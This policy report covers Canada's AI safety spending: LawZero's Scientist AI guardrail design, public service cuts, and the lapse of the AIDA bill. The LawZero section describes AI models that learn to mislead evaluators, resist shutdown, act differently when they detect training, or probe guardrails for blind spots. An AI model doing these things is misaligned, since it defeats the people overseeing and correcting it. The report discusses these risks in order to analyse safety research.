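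LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin he could see it reaching 100 within a year and well over 300 later. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that donors gave an initial US$30 million and the Gates Foundation added a major grant.

Federal support started small, with Bengio's Catalyst grant. CIFAR describes that project as training AI to explain what humans say, which is also a central idea of Scientist AI. In February 2026 Solomon said the government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, but he did not name a sum.

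Canada and Germany's joint funding for LawZero was announced on 16 September at the ALL IN conference in Montréal. LawZero's press release (2026) put it at "up to" $300 million. Canada is contributing $150 million and Germany €100 million, according to Yoon's *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (2026). At the exchange rate in TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, Germany's share is worth more than $160 million, so the $300 million total is probably rounded. The two countries' digital ministers had already agreed on a wider technology alliance in December 2025, according to *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025).

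LawZero plans to spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada, which it will set up with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. The release doesn't specify the funding period, payment schedule or conditions, who will own the resulting models, or whether the two governments may test them. The phrase "up to $150 million" suggests that part of the money depends on LawZero's progress or actual costs. The $150 million is an announced amount, and there is no public figure for what Canada has paid so far.

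It is hard to tell how much research the money will buy without knowing the period it covers. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including office space and benefits, a staff of 100 would cost $125 million over five years, leaving $175 million of the $300 million for computing and everything else. A staff of 300 would use up the full amount in four years, leaving nothing for computing.

An independent board and a Global Advisory Council govern LawZero. The release mentions no seat on them for either government. Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs the board. Other members of the two bodies include former prime ministers Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand and Stefan Löfven of Sweden, the author Yuval Noah Harari, and Mila's head, Valérie Pisano.

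### How Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI model can end up with dangerous goals that nobody gave it. A language model first learns to imitate text written by people, and it can pick up human goals in the process, such as surviving or getting its way. Developers then often train it further by rewarding answers that evaluators like, which can teach it to flatter or mislead them. Even a harmless goal can lead a capable agent to resist shutdown, because staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal.

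In a non-technical overview, LawZero breaks agency down into intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. It wants to build a system, called Scientist AI, that is highly intelligent but has as few goals and as little ability to act as possible. A criminologist can predict what a burglar will do without wanting to rob a house, and Scientist AI should likewise be able to predict what a deceptive AI agent will do without sharing its goals.

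Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, divide the system into three stages:

1. **Sorting the data.** Software rewrites the raw material as statements about the world. Most text becomes a record that somebody claimed something, with the source and date. Only measurements, computations, proofs and hypotheses still to be judged appear as plain statements of fact.
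2. **Predicting.** A neural network called the Predictor estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given everything in the data. A second component, the Explainer, can suggest possible explanations for the Predictor to weigh.
3. **Deciding what to release.** Ordinary, auditable program code passes on the answer, withholds it, or first asks the Predictor how much harm the answer or action might cause.

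The first stage is meant to keep human drives out of the system. If a training text contains the sentence "I must not let them switch me off", an ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like it. Scientist AI would instead learn that someone wrote the sentence and try to infer why. The writer may have been a novelist, a frightened patient or another AI.

The Predictor should also be "honest", a word the 2026 paper uses in a narrower sense than usual. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, but it bases its answers only on its starting assumptions and the data, and never on the effects those answers will have.

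### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent looks after a hospital's computers and proposes deleting a folder to free up space. The harm to avoid is the permanent loss of patient records, which has a 1% chance of happening even if the agent does nothing. The Explainer generates three explanations for the folder and the proposal. The Predictor then receives evidence that something changed the folder an hour ago, which would be unusual if it were an old copy. The numbers here are invented.

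| Explanation | Probability at first | Chance of a recent change if true | Probability after the discovery | Chance of harm if the agent deletes the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The folder is an old copy | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| The folder is the only current backup | 9% | 90% | 45% | 20% |
| An attacker has tricked the agent into destroying data | 1% | 90% | 5% | 50% |

The fourth column comes from Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability given new evidence. Multiplying the second column by the third gives 0.09, 0.081 and 0.009, which add up to 0.18. Dividing each product by 0.18 gives the new probabilities.

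The chance of harm is then an average over the explanations, weighted by how likely each one is:

0.50 × 0.01 + 0.45 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.12, or 12%

The guardrail compares this with the risk of doing nothing, using odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The odds of harm are 0.12 ÷ 0.88 = 0.136 for deleting the folder and 0.01 ÷ 0.99 = 0.0101 for doing nothing, so deletion makes the odds about 13.5 times as high. If the hospital accepts at most a fivefold increase, the guardrail blocks the deletion. (The paper uses logarithms, in which the increase is 2.6 and the limit 1.6.) Before the discovery, the chance of harm from deletion was 3.2%, and the odds were about 3.3 times those of doing nothing, so the guardrail would have allowed it.

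The most likely single explanation is harmless both before and after the discovery. A checker that considered only the most likely one would approve the deletion both times, which is why LawZero wants the system to consider several explanations.

The Predictor can also answer directly, without listing explanations. If it then gave a 3% chance of harm instead of 12%, the verdict would depend on how the question was asked. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes LawZero's training method, which penalises such contradictions. Earlier research cited in the paper found that language models break even simpler rules of probability, such as that the chances of rain and of no rain must add up to 100%.

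### What LawZero has shown so far

The main result of Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper is a proof that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that remains dangerous despite its own guardrail. A harmful plan would get past the guardrail only if the Predictor underestimated harm on many questions in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues argue that few of the possible Predictors do this and that nothing in the training rewards the ones that do.

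A much simplified calculation shows why coordination matters. If a plan had to pass ten checks, and the Predictor had an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly approving each, the chance of ten wrong approvals would be one in ten billion. But the mistakes may not be independent. A Predictor with no information about a new kind of cyberattack might make the same mistake ten times in a row.

The proof doesn't cover that case. It measures danger against what one could reasonably expect from the available data, so it can't rule out a hazard that the data don't reveal. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or misuse by people. The proof relies heavily on the assumption that dangerous Predictors are rare, and the support for that assumption is theoretical.

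The experiment that LawZero describes on its research page tested existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion weights, rather than Scientist AI. While a model processed a chosen sentence, the researchers either blanked out some of its internal signals or added random noise to them. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed, or how. All the models could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing examples, they could also learn to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. Qwen3-32B could do this to some extent without examples, and did better when the disturbance was stronger.

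This matters for safety because developers sometimes blank out signals during training and add noise during use. A model that notices the difference might work out that it is in training and behave better than it would later. The researchers asked the models directly, so the experiment doesn't show that models do this on their own. It does give some support to LawZero's view that testing behaviour isn't enough and that the system should have no motive to fake good behaviour.

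The rest is still largely a plan. The 2026 paper specifies what the data sorting has to achieve but provides no finished algorithm for it, although the safety argument depends on that step. In July 2026 LawZero announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale. No published result seems to compare a trained Predictor with the guardrails companies already use, or even to report how often the Predictor is right.

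### Can a predictor stay free of goals?

A prediction can affect its own outcome even if the AI system making it has no goals. Forecasting a candidate's defeat, for example, may discourage her supporters from voting and so make the forecast come true. A Predictor rewarded for accuracy in training could learn to make such forecasts. In the founding paper, Bengio and colleagues propose asking what would happen if the system didn't exist or had no influence. They would also withhold forecasts that could affect an election. This seems a good approach for elections, but in other cases the user may need a forecast that includes its own effects. A bank that asks whether its customers are about to withdraw their money wants to know what they will do after the forecast leaks.

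LawZero's more general approach is to keep the consequences of predictions out of training. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and nobody adjusts it based on what happened after people used its answers. The 2026 paper extends this condition to choosing between versions, so the results of using one Predictor must not influence which version is chosen next.

That will be hard to follow. Software companies improve a product by watching how it performs and keeping the version customers prefer. If LawZero did the same, it would bring back the kind of feedback it wants to remove, and Scientist AI might slowly learn to please its users. But ignoring a serious failure after release would be irresponsible, so LawZero will need a way to learn from failures without rewarding popular answers. A regulator or funder could reasonably ask to see it.

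Someone could also turn the Predictor into an agent. A program could use the Predictor to predict which of a thousand emails would most likely persuade a clerk to reveal a password, send that email, and repeat the process for the next step. The whole system would then have a goal, even though the Predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent this. In their design, the code around the Predictor contains any agency the system needs, people can inspect that code, and the guardrail checks its actions. This protects against accidents at LawZero but not against a thief who copies the Predictor and leaves out the guardrail, so if the research succeeds, the model's security will matter as much as its honesty.

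### Can it keep up with frontier models?

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would have to improve about as fast as the agents it supervises, because a very capable agent might write a program whose harmful effect only an equally capable system could spot. In the founding paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that their training method has a single best solution, and that more computing power should bring the Predictor closer to it, making it both safer and more accurate. They contrast this with evidence that ordinary models become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

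This would be a great advantage if it held in practice. But it concerns the direction of progress, and LawZero also has to make enough progress with much less money than the large developers. OpenAI alone was valued at US$852 billion in March 2026.

LawZero says it doesn't have to outbuild OpenAI. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that the immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models. She imagines working with companies such as Cohere to build LawZero's method into their systems, and perhaps later offering a new model. Starting with a guardrail is sensible, because checking a proposed action is often easier than thinking of it. But an agent that knows about the guardrail may look for actions the guardrail misjudges.

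Speed is another difficulty. For each explanation, the Predictor has to estimate the probability that it is true and the probability of harm if it is. With 20 explanations, a single action needs 40 estimates, and an agent may take hundreds of actions to finish a task. LawZero could use quick direct answers for routine steps and the slower method for risky ones, but the quick method would then have to identify which steps are risky. The Toronto rule checker is much faster because it only checks whether an agent broke a written rule. Scientist AI has the more useful but much harder task of catching harm that no written rule covers.

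Companies would also have to want the tool. A guardrail that blocks many harmless actions annoys customers, and no Canadian law requires developers to install one. There is a risk that companies will keep unsafe models and still not buy it. Ramadori says he would be happy if other companies made their models so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.

### Should one organisation get this much?

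Canada's $150 million is three times CAISI's first five-year budget and about 34 times what CIFAR had committed to named safety projects by March 2026. It would pay for 214 of CIFAR's Solution Networks at $700,000 each.

Those 214 networks could not build Scientist AI, however, because it needs a permanent team and a large amount of computing in one place, which small grants to professors can't provide. Companies are unlikely to pay for it either, since it would take years. Germany is adding slightly more than a dollar for each Canadian one, so the project gets more than twice what Canada puts in. If the government wants a serious alternative to the way companies now build AI, it probably has to concentrate its money somewhere, and few Canadian groups could use it as well as Bengio's.

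The strongest argument against funding LawZero is that it leaves Canada's AI safety spending poorly diversified. Nobody knows which approach to AI safety will work, and LawZero's depends on several unproven steps, any of which could fail. Other approaches in Canada, such as finding weaknesses in existing models, estimating rare failures and checking agents against written rules, are cheaper and could help with the systems people already use. The government did not have to cancel them to fund LawZero, but it has given them so much less that a failure at LawZero would leave Canada with little to show for most of its safety money.

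Germany's government doesn't present the project as a complete answer. In the week of the announcement, its digital ministry cautioned against expecting simple solutions to the dangers of AI, according to rbb's *Bundesdigitalministerium* (2026).

Funding LawZero also concentrates influence, because the government now relies on Bengio to describe the danger, advise on policy and build a remedy. He leads the International AI Safety Report, and he joined the National Council on AI a month after the funding announcement, so his council seat can't explain the decision to fund LawZero. His well-earned reputation makes it harder for an official to tell him that the project isn't working.

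LawZero's independence is also at stake. It chose to be a non-profit to stay "insulated from market and government pressures", BetaKit reported. Two governments have since promised it several times its initial donations, and its managers are thinking about products to sell. The ministers' statements in the press release are as much about sovereignty and jobs as about safety. A future minister could press LawZero to favour Canadian companies or produce something marketable before the next election. A long agreement with fixed payments would protect it from such pressure but make it harder to end funding if the research fails.

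Tying payments to evidence would be a reasonable compromise. Before releasing the larger sums for computing, the two governments could ask LawZero for a working method of sorting the data, and then for a small Predictor that catches more harmful actions than existing guardrails do at the same false alarm rate. Someone other than LawZero should choose the test cases and keep them secret. The agreement should also require LawZero to publish failures, because a clear finding that the method doesn't work would save other laboratories years of effort. Two percent of Canada's share would provide $3 million for outside testers, about two thirds of what CAISI's office and the NRC had to spend in an average year under the 2024 budget.

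## How do spending cuts affect hiring and programmes?

The government is reducing the federal public service from a peak of about 368,000 people in 2024 to about 330,000 by 2029. ISED, which houses CAISI, plans to eliminate about one in seven positions. The department-by-department savings in Budget 2025 don't include a cut to AI safety work. The reductions are more likely to hurt that work indirectly, by making specialists harder to recruit and leaving fewer people to oversee the AI tools that departments adopt to save labour.

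### What departments have to save

The Comprehensive Expenditure Review, the government's savings exercise, began in summer 2025. Most departments had to save 7.5% in the first year, CP24 (2025) reported. The target rises to 10% in the second year and 15% in 2028, according to iNFOnews.ca's *Defence expected to find operational savings even as its budget balloons*. National Defence, the border agency and the federal police only have to save 2% over three years.

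The Government of Canada's *Annex 3* (2025), part of Budget 2025, lists each organisation's share of the cuts. Planned reductions grow from $8.6 billion in 2026–27 to $12.8 billion in 2028–29. The 2028–29 figure is 4.9% of direct programme expenses, which are roughly what Ottawa spends apart from interest and its largest transfers to people and provinces. The overall cut is much smaller than 15% partly because some very large organisations have the 2% target.

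About $7 billion of the 2028–29 reductions should come from running the government more cheaply, and most of the rest from shrinking or ending programmes. ISED, by contrast, has to save $936.5 million that year, with only $51.3 million, or 5%, coming from government operations. The companies and organisations it funds therefore stand to lose more than its own offices.

### How the 28,000 jobs add up

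During the April 2025 election campaign, Carney promised "capping, not cutting" the public service. Seven months later, his government announced it would cut up to 40,000 jobs, according to Castanet's *Budget pledges to shrink size of public service by 40,000*. Other reports put the same plan at 28,000 because they count from March 2025 instead of the 2024 peak.

| Date | Public servants | Change from the row above |
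|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 367,772 | |
| March 2025 | 357,965 | −9,807 |
| March 2026 | 345,282 | −12,683 |
| August 2026 | About 332,000 | About −13,300 |
| Target for 2029 | About 330,000 | About −2,000 |

The first three counts come from the Treasury Board. They roughly match the count by the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who analyses federal finances for Parliament. The officer found that the federal public service lost more than 23,000 staff in two years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Federal public service has lost 23,000 staffers in two years* (2026).

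The August figure is less certain. It appears in Head Topics' *Federal government to spend $1 billion on AI and digital transformation*, a partly machine-written summary of CTV's budget coverage that gives no source for the number. If it is right, the public service lost more people in five months than in the previous year and is already close to its 2029 target. That may be true, since the review's cuts took effect in 2026, but the number could also come from a different way of counting. Budget 2026 proposed no further job cuts.

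Pat Kelly, a Conservative MP, told a House of Commons committee that the federal public service had already shrunk to 346,000 by September 2025. If that figure is right, almost all of the decline in the year to March 2026 happened before the government announced the review's results in November. Morrison (2026) reported in *About 10,000 federal public servants apply for early retirement* that about half of the jobs lost that year were casual, student and term positions. Departments can let these contracts run out without laying anybody off. But recent graduates often enter government through temporary jobs, and they are more likely than most public servants to have studied modern AI.

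### Attrition, early retirement and layoffs

The federal government planned to eliminate 16,000 full-time positions through the review and 12,000 through early retirement and attrition, in which departments don't replace people who leave for ordinary reasons, according to Head Topics' *Over 2,500 federal public servants leave voluntarily*.

Public servants who retire early normally lose 5% of their pension for each year, or 25% for five years, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Applications now open for the Early Retirement Incentive Program* (2026). The Early Retirement Incentive waived this reduction for employees who had worked for the government for at least ten years and were at least 50 or 55, depending on when they joined the pension plan. The government sent letters to about 68,000 people who might qualify, and 10,006 had applied by the July deadline. The Treasury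 Board Secretariat had confirmed 9,694 applications by 13 October. The last of these employees must leave by 20 January 2027.

Budget 2026 cuts departments' operating budgets by $100 million a year because of these retirements, starting in 2027–28. That is about $10,300 per retiree, far less than a salary. Departments have probably already counted many of the salaries towards their review targets, or expect to refill some of the jobs. The difference matters for CAISI because a department that can refill a retiree's job could hire someone who can test AI models.

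The third method is workforce adjustment, the formal process for eliminating a job that somebody holds. The Government of Canada's *Workforce reductions in the federal public service* lists figures for the core public administration, which covers most departments but not separate employers such as the NRC. By 14 October 2026, these departments had identified 18,809 positions to eliminate, including 832 executive positions. Of the total, 10,202 were filled, and most of the rest were vacant or about to become vacant. Departments had sent more than 26,000 letters warning employees that they might lose their jobs, well over twice the number of filled positions they had identified.

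Few people have been forced out so far. Of the employees who had to compete with colleagues to keep their jobs, 1,120 had succeeded, 479 had failed and 1,560 were still waiting for a result. Another 2,555 had left through voluntary departure programmes.

Voluntary departures are kinder than layoffs, but they give managers less control over which skills they lose. When too many people volunteer, departments choose among them by seniority. People who can evaluate AI systems also have better job offers elsewhere than most of their colleagues, so a cash payment for leaving is worth more to them. The government recognised this kind of risk in the security agencies. It kept "cyber spies" out of the early retirement incentive because those agencies were trying to recruit, according to CBC News' *Mounties, border officers and cyber spies shut out of early retirement incentive* (2026). The same reasoning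 would apply to civilian specialists in AI testing.

### The bodies that matter for AI safety

The table combines planned savings from Budget 2025 with position counts from October 2026. The two don't cover exactly the same cuts, since a department can save money without eliminating a job.

| Body | Savings in 2026–27 | Savings in 2028–29 | Positions to eliminate | Share of staff | Of these, filled |
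|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISED | $723.8 million | $936.5 million | 946 | 14.5% | 592 |
| NRC | $95.3 million | $190.6 million | Outside the count | | |
| Treasury Board Secretariat | $28.9 million | $57.8 million | 317 | 13.4% | 225 |
| Communications Security Establishment | $19.9 million | $19.9 million | Outside the count | | |
| Privacy Commissioner | None planned | None planned | Not shown | | |
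| Privy Council Office | $14.9 million | $29.8 million | 179 | 14.8% | 126 |
| Public Safety Canada | $15.3 million | $30.6 million | 377 | 21.1% | 357 |
| Statistics Canada | $54.0 million | $108.1 million | 900 | 11.9% | At least 764 |

The government plans to eliminate positions equal to 8.1% of staff across the core public administration. The share is well above that in every department in the table with a position count, but there is no sign that the government singled out AI. These shares are higher mostly because the departments do policy and administrative work and have the 15% target, while much of the total workforce is in large services such as prisons and the border agency.

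Public Safety Canada stands out because it is eliminating more than a fifth of its positions, almost all of which are filled. It develops policy on cybercrime and critical infrastructure, where attacks that use AI are a growing concern. Its savings plan mentions executives, administration, a library and a centre for resilience and continuity management, but no unit that works on AI.

The loss of about one position in eight is a much better guide to the Treasury Board Secretariat's capacity than the $28.9 million saving as a share of its total budget. The secretariat plans to spend about $11.8 billion in 2026–27, according to its *2026–27 Departmental Plan*, but much of that is money it manages for the whole government, such as employees' insurance. It can't use this money to pay the people who write the rules on AI.

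Budget 2025 lists no savings for the Privacy Commissioner's office, which means the office is not part of the planned reductions. But complaints have more than doubled in a year, so staff would have less time for each case even if the budget stayed the same.

### Has any AI safety work been cut?

Three cuts in the budget come close to AI safety work. The closest is at the Treasury Board Secretariat, which is letting temporary funding for the government's cyber security strategy run out. The government says the secretariat has finished developing the policy, guidance and central tools, and can now concentrate on coordination and support. About a year after this announcement, attackers hit federal systems, and the government said they had used AI. The attack casts doubt on whether a cyber security policy is ever finished, because methods of attack keep changing, but it doesn't show that the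 cut helped the attackers.

The second is at the NRC, which will give up some research capabilities and is looking for private investors for its photonics manufacturing centre. The centre makes components that AI data centres can use. The budget doesn't list the NRC's projects for CAISI or the planned AI Safety Lab among the affected activities.

Third, ISED will not renew some funding for its Global Innovation Clusters programme. That could slow AI adoption, but it wouldn't directly affect safety research.

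Public critics of the cuts mostly raise other problems. Sharon DeSousa, president of the Public Service Alliance of Canada, the largest federal union, wanted the government to protect front-line services and cut managers instead. David Macdonald, an economist at the left-leaning Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, told CTV News that the Ottawa area would lose about 14,000 full-time jobs between 2024 and 2028 (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Neither complaint concerns delayed AI evaluations or unfilled posts at CAISI.

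Any other effects have to be inferred from departmental totals, which are weak evidence. The Treasury Board's figures don't separate CAISI from the rest of ISED, so they don't show CAISI's size, vacancies or changes in leadership. ISED says it will reduce "specialized personnel", which could include AI experts but could equally mean accountants or trade analysts.

CAISI's budget sets an upper limit on its staff. Under the 2024 commitment, its office and the NRC's projects share about $4.6 million a year. If each employee costs $200,000, including benefits and office space, that would pay for 23 people and nothing else. The new $50 million would pay for another 50 if it covers five years and all of it goes to staff. Losing three people would barely affect ISED as a whole, but it would remove 13% of a 23-person team's capacity, and possibly the only person who knows how to run a particular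 kind of test.

The government has better information about the cuts but hasn't shared it. In January 2026 the Parliamentary Budget Officer complained of a lack of detail about the reductions, as the office had after a similar spending review in 2012 (*PBO information requests regarding Planned Reductions under the 2025 Comprehensive Expenditure Review*, 2026). When Kelly asked Shafqat Ali, the President of the Treasury Board, why he had refused to provide details on staffing, Ali began his answer with the government's general aim of spending less and investing more. The 2026–27 plans of 90 departments and agencies do set out savings and job cuts, CP24 (2026) reported, but departmental totals don't show whether a departing employee tested AI agents or did administrative work.

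### Why a larger budget doesn't fill technical posts

Federal pay depends on the job's classification and level, and the government negotiates most pay scales with unions. In a hypothetical case, the scale for a senior AI tester ends at $150,000 and a company offers the same person $250,000. If CAISI's budget doubled, it could hire twice as many people at $150,000, but it still couldn't offer anyone $250,000. A manager can sometimes classify a job at a higher level or add an allowance, but both need approval and have limits.

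Many good candidates would accept lower pay for secure, meaningful work. The cuts make that trade less attractive, because ISED has just warned 1,133 employees that they might lose their jobs and can't promise new recruits much security. Recruits would also be competing with current employees whose jobs are being cut. Employees who choose to stay on a priority list after losing their position have 12 months to find another federal job, and managers generally have to consider qualified people on the list before other applicants. By October, 530 people had chosen this option. Few of them are likely to be AI researchers, but checking the list adds a step to hiring.

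Security screening takes more time. Someone who handles a company's secret model or information about cyberattacks needs a clearance, and officials find it harder to check the background of a person who has recently lived in several countries, as many AI researchers have. Many federal jobs in Ottawa, especially those that involve managing people, also require both English and French, which narrows the field further. Screening matters because a tester with access to an unreleased model could do a lot of damage, and the language rules support public servants' right to work in either official language in much of the government. But a company can make an offer within days, and a candidate may not wait several months for the government's.

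Outside organisations avoid most of these obstacles. CIFAR, LawZero and the National AI Institutes set their own salaries, and their employees don't count towards the staff target of 330,000. A minister who wants more safety research can fund it through a contribution agreement without adding public servants. The $150 million for LawZero fits this pattern, although there is no evidence that the staff target influenced that decision.

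Outsourcing works well for research that benefits from academic freedom, but less well for testing a commercial model under a confidentiality agreement, briefing cabinet or judging whether an outside group's results are any good. The government needs its own experts for those tasks, or it will depend on the organisations it funds to assess themselves. Consultants are less likely than before to replace those experts, because the government also plans to cut spending on management and consulting services by 20% within three years, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Budget 2025*.

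### The talent letter and the fellowships

In July 2025, CIFAR, Amii, Mila and Vector warned the government that an "unprecedented global war for AI talent is underway", in a letter that The Canadian Press obtained and BetaKit later quoted. They asked for immediate federal support to keep the experts Canada already had and attract more. The four organisations would receive much of that money, but their warning could still be right, because the companies trying to hire their researchers can pay far more than a university.

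The government responded in May 2026 with $24 million for research chairs, ten months after a letter calling for immediate action. Budget 2025 had also included $1 billion over 13 years to recruit researchers from abroad, in all fields. But the same budget requires the three federal research granting councils to save $83 million a year, slightly more than the recruitment money's average of $77 million a year. The cuts may not cancel out all of the new money, since the councils may find some savings in administration and the recruitment money may arrive faster in the early years. Still, researchers recruited from abroad will soon apply for grants, and one of the councils with less money is NSERC, which helped fund the Toronto rule checker.

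None of this puts more technical experts inside government, but a fellowship programme in Budget 2026 is meant to. *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the programme provides $17.6 million over five years to bring in technical experts, professionals and academics for short periods to work on priority projects. They will join through the Build Canada Exchange, and the programme is linked to Digital Transformation Canada.

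Assuming each full-time fellow costs $200,000 a year, the money would pay for about 18 at a time across the whole government. A few of them could make a large difference to a team as small as CAISI's, but the stated purpose is digital services, and the government hasn't reserved any places for safety. A fellow could build a test for AI agents in a year, but would need longer to learn how a developer's models change from one release to the next.

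Another risk is that fellows from industry could return to a company whose products they helped the government test or buy. Clear rules on which files they can see and how soon they can work for a supplier would reduce this risk, but rules that are too strict may deter the people with the most relevant experience.

### Can AI make up for the missing staff?

The government argues that a smaller public service can be more productive, partly because AI will take over routine tasks. Global Government Forum's *Canada Budget sets out plans to modernise government* reported that finance minister François-Philippe Champagne promised a government that could deliver "smarter, faster, and more effectively". Departments list many examples in their savings plans. The public works department will introduce chatbots, the Department of Justice wants to use AI to meet growing demand for legal services, and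 the fisheries department will replace paper forms.

The tax agency makes the most specific claim. It expects automation to halve the repetitive work in one part of its risk scoring. It will put $149 million back into tax compliance and debt collection in 2028–29, and forecasts that this will improve federal finances by $1.17 billion that year, or nearly $8 for every dollar. Some of that gain would come from staff having more time for complicated cases, so it can't all be attributed to AI.

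GCtranslate, the government's AI translation tool, has translated more than 400 million words since June 2025. At 2,000 words a day, that would be 200,000 days of work for a human translator. But more than 310,000 public servants have access to the tool, so the average is only about 1,300 words each, or four or five pages in nearly a year and a half. Much of this text would probably have stayed in one language if translating it had cost money, so translating it may be useful without saving a translator's salary. The word count also doesn't show how many mistakes people had to correct.

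The unions doubt that fewer people can deliver everything the government has promised. The Public Service Alliance of Canada makes this argument about the latest budget in *Budget 2026*, and the Professional Institute of the Public Service, which represents many federal scientists and computer specialists, wants spending plans to match the available staff. Unions have an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but their point is hard to dismiss on AI safety, because the government has added a regulator, new evaluations and a certification mark to its plans while shrinking the departments that would have to prepare them.

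Macdonald objected after Budget 2025 that it wasn't clear which programmes the government would cut to meet its targets, CKOM reported. Without knowing that, nobody can tell whether a department is doing the same work with fewer people or has stopped doing some of it. It would be useful to compare waiting times, error rates and complaints before and after a department introduced an AI tool, and to count the staff who check its output.

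The schedule is also a problem because departments have been making savings since April 2026, but the government announced its $1 billion fund for large technology projects only in November and spread it over five years. At a press conference covered in Biometric Update's *Canada announces $1B in funding for digital overhaul of public services*, Joël Lightbound, the minister for government transformation, was still describing the projects' cost savings as something to expect. For the next year or two, many offices will have fewer staff but not yet the systems meant to help those who remain.

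Later budgets may not provide much relief. Kevin Page, a former Parliamentary Budget Officer, told Global News that interest on the federal debt is the fastest-growing part of spending and will leave ministers less room for new initiatives. CAISI is vulnerable because its first five-year commitment runs out around the end of the decade and it has no law of its own to protect it.

Using AI to save labour also creates safety work, because someone has to check whether a tool that sorts tax files or answers the public makes mistakes, and whom those mistakes hurt. The Treasury Board Secretariat writes the rules for these checks, and it will lose about 13% of its positions while the number of federal AI systems grows.

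## Why does Canada have no general AI law, and which rules apply instead?

Canada has no general AI law because its only attempt, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), died in Parliament in January 2025, and the current government has chosen not to bring it back. AI companies must instead follow older laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and crime, and some have signed a voluntary code. Two bills now before Parliament would add rules on chatbots and automated decisions. Even if both pass, a developer could release a model without first checking whether it can carry out cyberattacks.

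### What AIDA would have required

François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, introduced AIDA in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, a package that otherwise dealt mainly with privacy. It covered companies that developed, sold or ran AI systems in trade between provinces or countries. Most of its duties applied only to "high-impact" systems, a category that the government would have defined later by regulation. A company responsible for such a system would have had to:

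1. assess the risk of harm or biased results, and take steps to reduce it;
2. monitor whether those steps worked, and keep records;
3. publish a plain-language description of the system and its safeguards;
4. tell the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

The minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit, or told a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. He could also have delegated most of this work to the AI and Data Commissioner, a senior official in his own department.

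A company that broke these duties would have faced fines of up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum would have risen to $25 million or 5% for the worst offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious injury, if the injury then occurred. Individuals could also have gone to prison for these offences.

### The objections, and how the bill died

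Critics complained most often that the government was asking Parliament to approve only an outline of a law. For example, neither a company selling software that ranks job applicants nor the applicants could tell from the bill whether the software was high-impact. ISED expected the regulations to take at least two years after the bill passed.

ISED had also held no public consultation on AIDA before introducing it. Officials met hundreds of organisations afterwards, but by then they were discussing changes to a finished bill. Many academics and civil society groups wanted the government to withdraw it and start again. They also objected that the bill's commissioner would work for the minister responsible for promoting the industry. The bill covered only harm to individuals, not damage to an election or a community.

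In late 2023, Champagne proposed amendments that addressed some of these objections. They named seven kinds of high-impact use: employment decisions, access to services, biometric identification, the moderation and ranking of online content, health care and emergency services, courts and tribunals, and policing. They also added duties for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, regardless of use, and gave the commissioner more powers, though the post stayed inside ISED.

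The amendments made AIDA much clearer, but they came nearly a year and a half after the bill, so the House of Commons industry committee had to study the bill while it was still being changed. The committee spent most of 2024 on the privacy part and never reached AIDA's clauses. In January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation, the Governor General prorogued Parliament on his advice. That ended the session and every government bill that hadn't passed.

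### Why Solomon has not revived it

In his first speech as AI minister, in June 2025, Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that its economy could benefit from AI. He pointed out that the United States and China showed little interest in restrictions, which would leave a country of Canada's size regulating largely on its own. He proposed dealing with particular harms instead, starting with people's data and privacy.

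The government has kept to this approach. When it published AI for All, the law firm Blakes predicted new privacy and online safety bills but no comprehensive AI law, and the government introduced both bills within two weeks. Mondaq's *Ottawa Tables Long-awaited Federal Privacy Reform Legislation* describes the separation of privacy from AI regulation as deliberate and encouraged by many of those involved. Budget 2026 also proposed no successor to AIDA, according to Gowling WLG.

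Separating AI legislation from privacy reform made sense, since AIDA's problems had helped sink a privacy reform that many people wanted. Solomon's point about the United States and China is a better argument against heavy Canadian rules than against having any. A Canadian duty to report serious AI incidents would be useful even if no other country had one. *Legislative, regulatory changes are coming* (Schmitz, 2026) reports that the strategy promises a "safety-first approach grounded in law", but that description doesn't fit a plan with no law on AI as such.

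### The voluntary code

The government published a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI in September 2023, intended to apply until AIDA took effect. AIDA never became law, but the code is still in place.

Signatories promise to work towards six outcomes: accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight, and robustness (whether a system works reliably and resists attack). Developers' commitments include assessing how people might misuse a system, testing it by trying to make it fail, publishing its known limitations, and working on ways to detect the content it generates. If the system is open to the public, their additional commitments include a cyber security assessment.

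By early 2025 more than 40 organisations had signed the code, including Cohere, IBM, BlackBerry and Telus. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had not signed, so the code did not cover the companies with the most capable models, although several of them publish similar promises.

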